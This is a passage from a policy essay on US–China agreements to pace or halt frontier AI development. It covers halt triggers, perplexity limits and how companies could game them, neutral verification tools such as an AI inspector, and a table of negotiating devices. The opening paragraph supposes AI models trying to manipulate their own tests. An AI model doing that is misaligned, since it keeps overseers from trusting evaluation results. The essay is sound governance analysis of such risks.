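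Models in either country could be the first to try to manipulate their own tests. Such attempts are most likely to become known in laboratories that test thoroughly and publish the results, so this indicator might penalise honesty. If careful American laboratories reported such attempts and secretive laboratories did not, a joint halt would stop everyone based on the careful laboratories' reports, whereas a separate halt would stop only the careful laboratories.

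IFP proposes setting thresholds for automated AI research in advance. If one were crossed, companies would move people and compute to safety work, defence or ordinary applications. The leader would lose less than under a full halt because it could use the freed chips to serve customers. This would make the rule seem less fair to Beijing, which has fewer chips to use profitably.

### Limits based on perplexity

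A limit could also be defined by a single number. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* called for frontier laboratories to agree on shared safety principles, and raised the question of whether the whole field should slow down as it neared recursive self-improvement. Companies that agreed to slow down would need a common measure of how far their models had advanced. They could set a series of limits on that measure and let a company pass each one only after showing that its safeguards were adequate.

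One possible measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every word fragment that might come next. If *p* is the probability it gave to the fragment that actually came next, perplexity is e raised to the average of −ln *p*. A model that always gives the right fragment a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, the same as if it were choosing at random among four options. Better prediction lowers perplexity, to a minimum of 1, so a limit on capability would be a lower limit on perplexity.

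This measure has some advantages over a test of dangerous abilities. Anyone with the model and the text can calculate it with little compute, and it changes smoothly during training, so the parties could tell in advance when a model was nearing a limit.

But perplexity would miss much of what makes a model capable, and companies could easily game it. After the first stage of training, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and being rewarded for success. This can make a model much better at programming or hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

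A company could therefore stop the first stage of training just above the limit and put the rest of its compute into reinforcement learning. Unless the parties measured perplexity per character, it could also change its score without changing the model's ability by dividing text into different fragments. The parties would also have to agree on which text to use for the test. If one company supplied private text, its rivals could not train on it or check it. The choice between English and Chinese text would also favour some models over others.

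A perplexity limit would probably stop American companies first, because predicting text better usually takes a great deal of compute and they have more of it. Chinese companies have done well with less compute, partly through distillation and reinforcement learning, so one of their models could become dangerous while its perplexity was still above the limit. The United States would then face the same problem as with a compute threshold, and might wait longer than it would under a direct test of dangerous abilities. This is inferred from how the companies train their models, and comparing the models' perplexity on the same text could show that it is wrong.

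Beijing would also have to rely on American companies to report the perplexity of their closed models, while Washington could measure the perplexity of published Chinese models itself.

### Measurement that neither side controls

A neutral way to check compliance would help with almost every other proposal. IFP describes several possible tools. Meters that track a data centre's power use could indicate whether its chips were training a model or serving customers. Inspectors could automatically rerun a small sample of the work to check that it matched what the owner had declared. An AI inspector could examine secret files, report only whether the owner had broken the agreement, and then erase its memory.

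The AI inspector would come close to Coe and Vaynman's ideal of an inspection that reveals only whether a state is complying, so it would protect American laboratories' methods as well as Chinese state secrets.

None of these tools is ready. IFP estimates, optimistically, that barely 50 people in the world work on the technology. Without it, governments would have to carry out large-scale inspections or shut down data centres, and pacing could turn into a pause because nobody could verify anything more precise.

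IFP wants the American testing centre CAISI to lead a consortium with industry to develop the tools. That makes practical sense, but Beijing would have little reason to trust an American inspector that could read Chinese files. IFP also recommends that the two governments discuss which tools to use and whether they or a third party would do the audits. Designing the tools jointly from the start would be slower but more likely to produce something both would accept. Even then, tools that show how a company is using its chips would not show whether a model had reached a dangerous capability, so a halt trigger would also need a neutral test for that.

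### How the devices compare

Governments could also set unequal ceilings, as the naval powers did with their ratio of 5:5:3. Suppose the United States has 9 units of training compute and China has 1. Ceilings of 6 and 2 would make the United States idle a third of its chips and let China double its supply, reducing the ratio from 9:1 to 3:1. But the treaty would state openly that China was entitled to only a third as much compute as the United States, and Japan found its lower naval ratio hard to bear even with compensation.

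| Device | What it costs | Suspicion it answers | Suspicion it creates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint halt with permitted catch-up | The United States loses part of its lead | China's, that a halt will keep it behind | America's, that China will train past the agreed level |
| Chip access in return for restraint | The United States gives up part of its hardware advantage | China's, that controls exist only to contain it | America's, that China could cheat faster |
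| Shared benefits | The United States gives up models, money or compute | China's, that only the leader will profit | China's, that access could end, and America's, that shared weights could spread |
| Unequal ceilings | Depends on the ratio | America's, that it will lose its whole lead | China's, that second place will be permanent |
| Automatic expiry | Both may lose protection before AI is safe | China's, that a temporary halt will never end | Each side's, that the other is preparing to race |
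| Neutral measurement | Both reveal some secrets | Each side's, that the other is cheating | Each side's, that the other has influenced the test |

Some of these terms work badly alone. Automatic expiry gives China the right to leave a halt, but China may leave in a weaker position than it entered if the American stock of chips has grown faster in the meantime. China would therefore also need access to chips, but that would leave less time to detect cheating, so the United States would need better measurement before it could safely agree.

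The two sides would also disagree about who should deliver first. American officials would want proof of Chinese restraint before they handed over chips, while Chinese officials would want the chips before they gave up their chance to catch up. Negotiators could divide the exchange into small steps, starting with a few monitored data centres and a limited supply of chips. Scher and colleagues likewise propose reaching their full agreement in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures. Small steps limit what either side can lose to a broken promise, but they take time, during which both countries would be training more capable models.
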